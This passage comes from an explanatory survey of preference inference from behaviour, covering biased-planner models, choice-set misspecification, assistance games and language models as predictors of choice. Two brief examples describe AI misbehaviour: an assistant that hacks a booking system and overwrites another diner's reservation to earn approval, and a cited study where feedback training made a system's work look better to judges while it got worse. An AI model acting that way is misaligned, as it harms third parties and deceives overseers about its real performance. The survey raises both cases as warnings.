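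These tests were fairly easy because the observer had only one number to find. Mixing in the right answer also guarantees that each model is better than the last, whereas a psychologist who adds a bias to a model can't be sure of improving it.

### Treating a bias as noise

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, looked at larger errors. They simulated eight kinds of imperfect planner in 20 random environments, and the observer had to pick the true reward function from 64 candidates.

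The observer was first given the correct model of the planner. With enough data, seven of the eight kinds of biased planner were more informative than a perfectly rational one, at least when the bias had the right strength. The exception was a planner that weighs gains and losses differently and responds less and less as amounts grow. Optimists, who overestimate the chance of good outcomes, were the most informative, followed by planners who treat the possible outcomes of an action as almost equally likely, and then by noisily rational planners with a β of 10.

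A driving simulation illustrates how mistakes can be informative when they depend on what the person wants. The observer started with four equally likely reward functions, which differed in how much the driver cared about speed. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two cars whatever the reward function, so the observer learned almost nothing and still gave the true one a probability of about 0.25. A driver who planned only three steps ahead also merged in most cases, but went off the road to overtake if speed mattered enough. This difference raised the typical probability of the true reward function to about 0.5.

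Chan and colleagues then had the observer treat every planner as noisily rational. The results were often worse than if the observer had ignored the behaviour and kept the starting probabilities. The café case shows how this can happen. Suppose the far café is worth 8 to the woman, but she goes to the near one because she looks only two blocks ahead. The observer starts with a probability of one third for each of the values 4, 6 and 8, and assumes noisy rationality with β = 1. The probability the observer gives to the true value falls to 0.08 after one trip and 0.01 after two, so more data makes the observer more certain of the wrong answer.

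Even an inexact model of the person's bias helped. In many cases, an observer who assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength did much better than one who assumed random errors. Treating a planner with a short horizon as one who discounts the future steeply also helped. However, all the people in these experiments were simulated, and each had only one bias.

### Options the person never had

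An observer can correctly model how a person plans and still be wrong about which options the person was choosing between. In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020), a shopper buys an expensive bag of peanuts in flashy packaging because he hasn't noticed the cheaper, bigger bag beside it. A robot that assumes he compared the two will infer that he likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

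Freedman and colleagues simulated a robot that was wrong about which options a person had, using four grids with patches of lava. The robot learned from one route that the simulated person chose. They measured regret, which is how much worse the robot then did than a robot that knew the person's real options.

| The person's real options | Was the best route among them? | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
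| More than the robot assumed | Yes | 0.04 |
| Fewer than the robot assumed | Yes | −0.04 |
| Some the robot left out, but not all it assumed | Yes | −0.001 |
| Fewer than the robot assumed | No | 0.23 |
| Some the robot left out, but not all it assumed | No | 2.06 |

The median regret was 0 in every row, so the typical error did no harm. Negative regret means the wrong assumption happened to help. The first two rows mirror each other because swapping the real and assumed options turns one row into the other, and the person still picks the same best route.

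The average in the last row was high because a few cases had very high regret, up to 24.7. In one example, the person could choose only between two bad routes and took the one with slightly less lava. The robot's model left out the other bad route and wrongly included several shorter routes with less lava. The person's choice therefore looked like the worst one available, and the robot inferred that they preferred lava and longer routes.

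Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming too many options rather than too few, which makes the case in the last row less likely. That seems sensible, although assuming too many options was also the robot's mistake with the peanuts. If a person chooses an option that the robot's model excludes, the robot can at least detect that the model is wrong, and Freedman and colleagues recommend that it then switch to a safe default.

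### Teaching or simply acting

People sometimes behave differently because they know someone is learning from them. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, give the example of a person showing a robot whether it may walk on the grass. If grass is fine, someone who is just walking is equally likely to use the grass or the pavement, while someone who is teaching will make a point of using the grass. A robot that expects teaching will therefore take a walk on the pavement as strong evidence that grass is forbidden, and this conclusion is too strong if the person was just walking.

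Milli and Dragan prove that this error is at least as bad as the opposite one. Let H₀ be a person who simply acts and R₀ the robot that responds best to such a person. Let H₁ be a person who teaches R₀, and R₁ the robot that responds best to H₁. If U is how well the two do together,

U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁)

The first and third steps hold because each robot is the best one for the kind of person it assumes. The middle step holds because a person who teaches R₀ competently does no worse than one who ignores it. So a robot that wrongly assumes the person isn't teaching does at least as well as one that wrongly assumes the person is.

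They tested this on recordings of 60 people crossing coloured tiles, some of which took points away. One group played only for themselves, while the other knew that a learner would watch and that the learner's points would count towards their bonus. The robot had to work out which colours were safe. As the proof predicts, expecting teaching from people who were simply playing was the worse mistake. More surprisingly, the robot that expected no teaching did slightly better even with people who were trying to teach, though that difference wasn't statistically significant.

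One reason is that people taught inconsistently. The teaching model described behaviour better than the simple model for only 70 per cent of the people trying to teach. In simulations, this much variation lowered the accuracy of the robot that expected teaching to 90 per cent and hardly affected the other robot. This variation explains only part of the gap, so people must also have departed from the teaching model in other ways.

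Milli and Dragan then gave the robot a mixture of the two models, which predicted the would-be teachers' moves much better, but the robot's inferences didn't improve. Their small example of how this can happen works just as well with cafés. Of nine customers, three prefer tea and six prefer coffee. Two of the tea drinkers go to a tea house and one to a bakery. Two of the coffee drinkers go to the bakery and four to a coffee bar. Model 1 has the correct proportions, while model 2 wrongly predicts that two thirds of coffee drinkers go to the bakery.

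| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of all nine choices, given the tastes | 0.0033 | 0.0008 |
| Chance that a bakery customer prefers coffee | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Probability of all nine tastes, given the choices | 0.125 | 0.148 |

Model 1 predicts the choices four times as well, but model 2 is better at inferring tastes. This is because the observer started by assuming that tea and coffee drinkers are equally common, and the error in model 2 happens to offset the error in that assumption. Correcting one mistake in a model can make the inference worse if another mistake was cancelling it out.

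### Why the findings differ

The theorems of Skalse and Abate don't conflict with those of Hong and colleagues, because they concern different questions. Skalse and Abate seek a guarantee for every possible reward function, including that of the woman who values a tram ride at 453. Hong and colleagues assume that a single reward function fits best, which excludes her. They also measure error by the squared difference between reward weights. Skalse and Abate object that two reward functions can be close by this measure and still rank policies in opposite orders. They add that the data rarely single out one reward function, and that Hong and colleagues don't establish when their log-concavity condition holds.

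In practice, the relevant difference is how much the observer already knows. Hong and colleagues describe the situation of an observer who has to find one or two numbers within a sensible range, from choices that vary with those numbers. Fitting a separate reward to each of thousands of states is much closer to the situation that worries Skalse and Abate.

Chan and colleagues' results show a different problem, the harm done by a model of the person that is far from correct. Their observer had only 64 candidates to choose from and still ended up less accurate than its starting probabilities. A guarantee that small errors do little harm doesn't help an observer who makes an error as large as treating a short-sighted person as a noisy one.

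*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a result for a milder error, where a person behaves as a noisily rational agent would with slightly wrong rewards. The inferred reward function then works about as well in new environments as those slightly wrong rewards would. This is reassuring when someone has slightly misunderstood a task, but it doesn't cover mistakes that are large or don't fit any reward function close to the true one.

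### Warning signs

A noisily rational model of a person can be wrong and still fit their behaviour in one environment perfectly, if its reward function is the logarithm of the choice probabilities. Problems show up only when the observer limits the reward function, for example to a few features, or compares behaviour across several environments.

An implausible β is one sign that the model of the person is wrong. Suppose the observer knows that R is 14 and that the late filer has filed every one of many such claims on day 3. If the observer ignores present bias and fits only β, the best value is about 0.35, because each claim seems to involve two mistakes. With that β he would file on day 1 about 54 per cent of the time, but he never does. A low β suits someone erratic, and he files on the same day every time. A β that keeps growing as the records accumulate is also suspicious. This would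 happen with a woman who has never noticed the near café, because she would seem never to make a mistake.

Another sign is a model whose fit looks good overall but which fails in one type of situation, as with the weekday and weekend trips. A model without a planning horizon may accurately predict the choices of a woman who doesn't plan far ahead whenever both cafés are within two blocks, but fail whenever one is further away.

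A third sign of a wrong model is that the inferred rewards change from one environment to another. Suppose the far café is worth 10 to the woman and her discount factor γ is 0.9, but the observer ignores discounting. The observer will infer that the café is worth 7.29 when she chooses from three steps away, and 9 when she chooses from one step away. A value that rises steadily as she gets closer suggests that the model has left out discounting or the effort of walking, though her tastes might also have changed.

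## Collecting better evidence and testing the inferred preferences

An observer who spots one of these signs won't learn much from watching the same walk for another month. The observer will usually learn more by asking the woman a question, changing her surroundings, or offering her something and seeing whether she takes it.

### What to collect besides behaviour

The most common kind of question is a comparison, in which the observer describes two cafés or shows two routes on a map and the woman picks one. She can compare cafés she has never visited, so her answers can cover situations that her daily walk doesn't. The observer has to assume that she can picture both options and would want the same thing if she were there.

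Corrections happen while a machine is already doing something for her. If a delivery robot sets off towards the far café and she turns it round, the observer learns something about her preferences without taking extra time. This assumes she was paying attention and left the rest of the robot's behaviour alone because she was happy with it.

Asking a person for her reasons can reveal a feature that the observer left out. For example, she may have spent a year walking to the same place because her brother runs it. But people don't always know why they chose something, and they may give the reason that sounds best.

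Researchers can also use questions to establish what a value means before they measure how much a person cares about it. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, do this with simulated people. They use comparisons to learn what each value means in practice, and behaviour to infer how much weight each person gives it. In one case, the simulated people choose routes on a map based on Shanghai's roads, where the values are correlated, which makes the weights harder to infer. If safe streets are nearly always quiet ones, it is hard to tell from a traveller's routes which of the two they care about.

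The observer can also ask the person again after she has had time to think. This relies on a normative assumption that reflection improves her choices, like the assumptions needed to tell a preference from a mistake.

### One formula for many kinds of evidence

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that a single formula can cover most of these. The person picks an option c from a set C. Each option stands for something the machine could do, written ψ(c), and the person is noisily rational about the result:

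P(c) = exp(β × r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β × r(ψ(c′)))

The sum runs over every option c′ in C. Only the set of options and their meanings change from one kind of evidence to another.

| What the person does | Options in the model | What each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Compares two routes | The two routes | Itself |
| Demonstrates a route | Every possible route | Itself |
| Pushes a robot's arm | Every possible push | The planned movement, smoothly bent to fit the push |
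| Switches a robot off | Switch it off, or do nothing | The robot stays where it is, or carries on |
| Says "avoid the rug" | Every instruction they might have given | An average over the routes that obey it |
| Scolds a robot | Praise or scold | What the robot did, or what the person expected |

The option set explains some everyday inferences. A robot told "do not go into the water" could obey by standing still, but someone who wanted it to stand still would have said so.

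Suppose a robot is fetching coffee from the far café, and waiting for it reduces the coffee's value to the woman by 3, as much as walking there would. The coffee is worth 4, 6 or 8 to her, so 1, 3 or 5 after the wait. She presses stop, which leaves her with nothing. With β = 1, she would do this with probability 0.27, 0.05 or 0.01, respectively. If the observer initially considered the three values equally likely, this one press raises the probability of the lowest value from one third to 0.83.

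The observer can easily combine different kinds of evidence by multiplying their likelihoods and giving each kind its own β. Multiplying the likelihoods assumes that the kinds of evidence are independent given the reward function.

### Where the formula goes wrong

The conclusion depends on whether the listed options include everything the woman could have done. Suppose she could also have sent the robot to the near café, which is worth 3 after the wait. By pressing stop she turned that down too, so perhaps she doesn't want coffee at all, or had to leave for a meeting. With this third option included, the same press raises the probability of the lowest value only to 0.58. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge this risk, and also point out that a person's choice between correcting a robot and switching it off is itself informative.

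The observer can also be wrong about what an option means to the person choosing it. *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment* (Dragan, 2024) gives the example of someone who asks an AI system to book a table at a full restaurant. The AI breaks into the booking system and replaces another customer's name with the user's. The user sees a reservation and gives a thumbs up. The formula counts that approval in favour of everything the AI did, but the user approved only what they could see.

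The formula also doesn't remove systematic mistakes. Jeon and colleagues justify it by imagining a person who settles for something good enough, so that their average result falls short of the best by a fixed amount. The noisily rational policy is the most random one that fits this description. But the late filer's choices aren't random. If someone asks him a week ahead whether he would rather file on day 1 or day 2, he says day 1, but on day 1 itself he says day 2. An observer who asked him only once would get a clear answer and not know that he gives the opposite answer at the other time.

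### Choosing the next question

A good question is one whose answer would differ depending on what the person wants. One way to measure this takes the observer's uncertainty about the answer and subtracts the average uncertainty that would remain if the observer already knew the reward function:

information = H(answer) − average of H(answer, given r)

H is entropy, which is 1 bit for a fair coin toss and 0 for a certain outcome. Suppose again that the far café's coffee is worth 4, 6 or 8 to the woman, with equal probability. Asking "far café or near café?" gives about 0.32 bits of information, because her likely answer depends on which value is correct. Asking "far café or no coffee?" gives about 0.10 bits, because she would probably choose the café in every case.

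Jeon and colleagues used a related rule to choose between demonstrations and comparisons in simulated grids. Demonstrations were better early on because a single route rules out many reward functions at once. Comparisons became more useful later, for settling the remaining fine differences. The simulated people made no mistakes, but real people answer least reliably when the differences are finest.

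### Machines that share the person's goal

An observer who is also going to help can learn while helping. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues described this situation in 2016 as a game between a person and a machine, now usually known as an assistance game. Both players receive the same reward,

R(s, a_person, a_machine, θ)

but only the person knows θ, which says what the reward depends on. The machine starts with probabilities for each possible θ and updates them from what the person does. It scores nothing for guessing θ correctly. It does well only if the person does, so it should ask a question only when the answer might change its next action by enough to be worth the bother.

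Suppose the machine has to decide where to get the woman's coffee before it has seen her choose a café. The near café gives her 3 after the wait, and the far one gives her 1, 3 or 5. Both average 3. If the machine could ask her and get a truthful answer, it would pick the better café in each case and get her 3, 3 or 5. That averages 3.67, so the question is worth 0.67. After the machine has seen her choose the far café once, the same question is worth only 0.16, because the answer is less likely to change its decision. If each interruption reduces her total by 0.3, the machine should ask at the start but not after that one trip.

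The person also has a reason to behave differently in this game, because showing the machine what she likes will benefit her later. A machine that treats too much of her behaviour as teaching can misread her, as in the example of the walkers on the grass.

The same reasoning can make a machine accept a veto. Suppose it is considering a restaurant booking that is worth either 4 or −6 to her, with equal probability. Booking without asking is worth −1 on average, and doing nothing is worth 0. If the machine announces its plan and lets her stop it, the average is 2, because she stops only the bad booking. If she makes the wrong decision one time in ten, the average falls to 1.5. If she vetoes at random, the average is −0.5, and the machine should do nothing. So whether the machine should defer to her depends on how reliable it estimates she is. The argument for deferring also assumes that she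 knows θ, which may not be true of someone who has just moved to the city.

### Proposals that people can check

Many AI assistants now work by suggesting a change that the user accepts or rejects. A rejection is ambiguous. A programmer who turns down a huge rewrite of their code may dislike it, or may just not have time to read it. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, include the cost of checking in the model of the person:

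P(accept) = 1 / (1 + exp(−κ[gain − ρ × g(d)]))

The gain is how much better the proposal is for the person, and d is the proposal's distance from what they have now. The function g turns that distance into effort, ρ is how much the effort puts this person off, and κ is how decisively they respond.

An assistant that doesn't know ρ can learn it from the answers. Zhu and colleagues give an example where the gain is d, the effort is d², κ is 1 and ρ is 0.5. The last column below measures how sharply the answer depends on ρ.

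| Size of the change, d | Chance of acceptance | Information about ρ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 0.18 | 12.1 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 4.5 |

Proposing a tiny change reveals little because anyone can check it, and so does proposing an enormous one, because everyone rejects it. The most informative proposal is one the person will probably turn down. Zhu and colleagues prove that this holds quite generally in their model, as long as effort eventually grows faster than the gain.

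Their planner looks two proposals ahead and accounts for what it would learn from each answer. In one simulated task, the user wants to reach the end of one of four branches, and the assistant has five proposals to get them there. When checking took a lot of effort, the planner succeeded in 51.5 per cent of runs. An assistant that also estimated the user's limits but looked only one step ahead succeeded in 21.5 per cent. In a smaller task with two proposals, the planner always began with a modest suggestion to find out which of two goals the user preferred, and succeeded in 81.5 per cent of runs. A planner that looked equally far ahead but ignored what it would learn succeeded in 55.5 per cent.

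When checking took little effort, the planner had no advantage over simpler methods. The simulated users also followed exactly the formula that the planner assumed, so these results show the benefit of having a correct model of the user. A real programmer might depart from that formula, for example by rejecting a small change out of irritation at repeated interruptions.

### Language models as interpreters

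Language models are trained on a great deal of writing about what people want and why they fail to get it, so they might supply the assumptions that are needed to infer preferences from behaviour but are hard to write down. This depends on whether they model human choice realistically.

In 2024, large language models overestimated how rationally people choose, at least between gambles. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, asked several models to predict people's choices in 9,831 problems. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with the rule of always taking the gamble that pays more on average. People's real choices had a correlation of only 0.48 with that rule. When GPT-4o was asked to predict monkeys' choices instead, its answers were closer to what the humans had done.

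They then tested how models infer preferences from choices. The models read descriptions of 47 choices between bundles of sweets and ranked them by how strongly each suggested that the chooser liked a particular sweet. GPT-4o's ranking had a correlation of 0.97 with people's ranking. It also closely matched the ranking from a model that assumes people choose rationally, because people tend to interpret others as more rational than they really are. The test had no record of the chooser's real tastes, so the agreement shows only that GPT-4o interprets choices as people do. Both might wrongly conclude that the late filer hardly cares about his money.

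Later evidence is mixed. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) gave many language models experiments designed to reveal human biases. The more advanced models answered questions about preferences more like people do, but often gave the rational answer to questions about beliefs. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026), a review of strategic games, finds that models are generally fairer, more cooperative or closer to game theory's predictions than people are. These results concern the models' own choices, which may differ from the choices they predict others will make.

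*BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 20 models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro, predict individual people. When given someone's answers to all but one question in a personality survey, the best model predicted the remaining answer, from five options, 49 per cent of the time. When the models were given only facts such as the person's age and sex, the best score was 32 per cent. The leading general-purpose models' predictions also differed too little from person to person, with between 53 and 70 per cent of the real variation. Centaur, the model trained on psychology experiments, reproduced 93 per cent of the variation but came 18th out of 20 at predicting individuals. A system that infers preferences by assuming everyone is close to average will tend to treat choices that reflect unusual tastes as mistakes.

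BehaviorBench includes backward questions, but these are about a person's age or personality, not what the person wants. So it remains unclear how well current models infer preferences from choices.

A language model can also do one step of the inference, with Bayes' rule used for the rest. In *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026), a robot and a person build something together, but only the person knows their target. A language model predicts what the person would do under each possible target, and the robot compares these predictions with what the person does. The robot therefore doesn't have to work out a best policy for every target. If the language model predicts that people will act more rationally than they do, the robot will treat a slip as stronger evidence about the target than it is, just as it would if β were too high.

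Researchers could also ask a language model what people want instead of inferring it from behaviour. Dragan called this promising in 2024 but showed a model giving opposite answers to the same moral question, depending on whether the prompt asked for an explanation.

### Whether preferences are the right thing to look for

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that researchers who want AI systems to respect human values should stop treating preferences as the basic thing to find. Some of their objections are mathematical. A reward that depends only on the present state can't express the wish to keep a promise unless the state records that the person made one. A single number also can't represent options that someone can't rank, such as living in a democracy but risking severe poverty, and living securely without political freedom.

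Their deeper objection is that people construct preferences out of reasons. Suppose two women both prefer the far café, one because her brother runs it and the other because it pays its staff properly. If the brother sells the café, only the second woman will still prefer it, and an observer who recorded only the women's rankings couldn't have predicted this difference. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose modelling a decision in three stages. The person evaluates the options by each value separately, weighs the values against each other as far as possible, and then decides.

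A reward function can handle the café example if the brother and the wages are treated as two more features and the state includes a record of promises. This works less well for a value such as helpfulness, which depends on what somebody else is trying to do. A weighted sum also still assumes that the person can always trade one value against another. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that inferring rewards suits narrow tasks where people are willing to make such trades. Choosing a route to the airport is such a task, but choosing a country to live in probably isn't.

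They also want AI assistants to follow standards for being a good assistant that everyone affected could agree on, instead of maximising the satisfaction of their users' preferences. This would rule out some bad behaviour, such as taking over someone's decisions for their own good. But an assistant sent to buy coffee would still have to find out which coffee the person wants. And learning what standards people would agree on requires interpreting what they say and do, which again means telling their values from their mistakes.

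To address that problem, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest assuming that people make good use of limited mental resources. Like Lewis's principles, this assumption rules out absurd explanations of the woman's walk, but it doesn't settle whether she prefers the far café or missed the sign for the near one.

### Four tests of an inferred preference

Evidence that went into an inference can't also test it. The tests below run from the easiest to the hardest.

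| Test | What a pass supports | What could pass and still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Choices that the observer held back | Good prediction in familiar situations | A copy of the person's habits |
| A changed environment | The reward function separates whatever the change separated | A model that is wrong about things the change left alone |
| A randomised field experiment | Good prediction of what an intervention does | A model that predicts the response for the wrong reason |
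| The person's later endorsement | The person accepts the preference as their own | A flattering account, or one with hidden costs |

In early work from 2008, Brian Ziebart and colleagues collected data on more than 100,000 miles of driving by 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. They inferred weights for features such as road type, speed and turns, then tested the weights by predicting trips they had held back. Their predicted routes overlapped with the real ones for about 79 per cent of the distance, compared with about 72 per cent for the fastest route. So the drivers behaved as if they cared about something besides time. They may have preferred main roads or just known them better, and we can't tell which from a test in the same city during the same weeks.

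The Google Maps project is a much larger case of the same kind. Rawat and Rust call it, to the best of their knowledge, the largest published real-world application of IRL. They report that its reward function has 360 million parameters, estimated from the 110 million trips. The 16 to 24 per cent improvement in route quality mainly means that the model better matches the routes people took, which is useful to someone who wants directions. This is good evidence that the model predicts well, but weaker evidence that it has recovered travellers' preferences, because a model with so many parameters can give individual stretches of road their own values without explaining why people use them. If some of the travellers were following an app's directions, their routes also partly reflect the app.

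Changing the environment is a stricter test, especially if the observer picks a change for which the rival explanations give very different predictions. The true reward function and the absorbed one, which ignores the cost of walking, both fit the woman's original choices. If the far café moves next door to the near one, the probability that she chooses it is 0.98 under the true function and 0.88 under the absorbed one. Even if she goes there 30 times in a row, the odds favour the true function by only about 26 to 1. If roadworks double the cost of walking instead, the probabilities that she chooses the far café are 0.27 and 0.88. Five trips, four of them to the near café, would then favour the true function by more than 400 to 1.

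In the real world, other things often change at the same time as the roadworks. A randomised experiment deals with this by assigning the change at random. Petra Todd and Kenneth Wolpin (2006) used one in Mexico, where the PROGRESA programme paid poor rural families whose children attended school. The government had chosen at random which of 506 villages would receive the payments first. Todd and Wolpin estimated a model of parents' decisions from families who weren't receiving the money, then used it to predict how the payments would affect schooling. The predictions were reasonably close to the measured effects.

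Because children's wages varied, the researchers could predict the effect of a payment that none of those families had received. Suppose a child could earn 10 a week, and the programme pays 3 a week for attending school. Sending the child to school then costs the family 7 a week instead of 10. The family should therefore behave like one that has 3 more in weekly income and whose child could earn 7, and the data included families in similar positions.

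This is a much harder test than predicting more trips by the same drivers, and it shows that the model captured how families respond to money. But a payment for attending school works like the voucher at the near café, so reward functions that differ only by potential shaping all predict the same response. The experiment therefore gives more support to predictions about other payments than to predictions about changes such as building a school closer to the village. Todd and Wolpin also used the model to design a payment schedule that should raise schooling more at a similar cost, but the experiment didn't test that schedule.

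None of these tests shows that people wanted what they chose. A model could predict the late filer's filing dates perfectly, including how a bonus would change them, and still wrongly attribute his delay to a taste for deadlines. Claims that a policy would make people better off, like the one about Danish car taxes, need some reason to think people would stand by the inferred preferences.

An observer can test inferred preferences by asking the people concerned, preferably after they have lived with the results. For example, the observer could offer the late filer two services, one that files his claims on day 1 and one that reminds him on day 3, without telling him which one the model predicts he will prefer. He could try each for a few months and then keep one. Asking later matters because people are easily pleased by what they can see, as the restaurant booking showed. Dragan describes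 a study in which training on human feedback made a system's work look better to its human judges while its real performance got worse.

The man's answer may still depend on when the observer asks. If he signs up for automatic filing in March and cancels it on the morning of the next claim, he has endorsed both plans. The observer could give more weight to the decision the man made with time to think, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend, or ask him which decision he would like a machine to follow.
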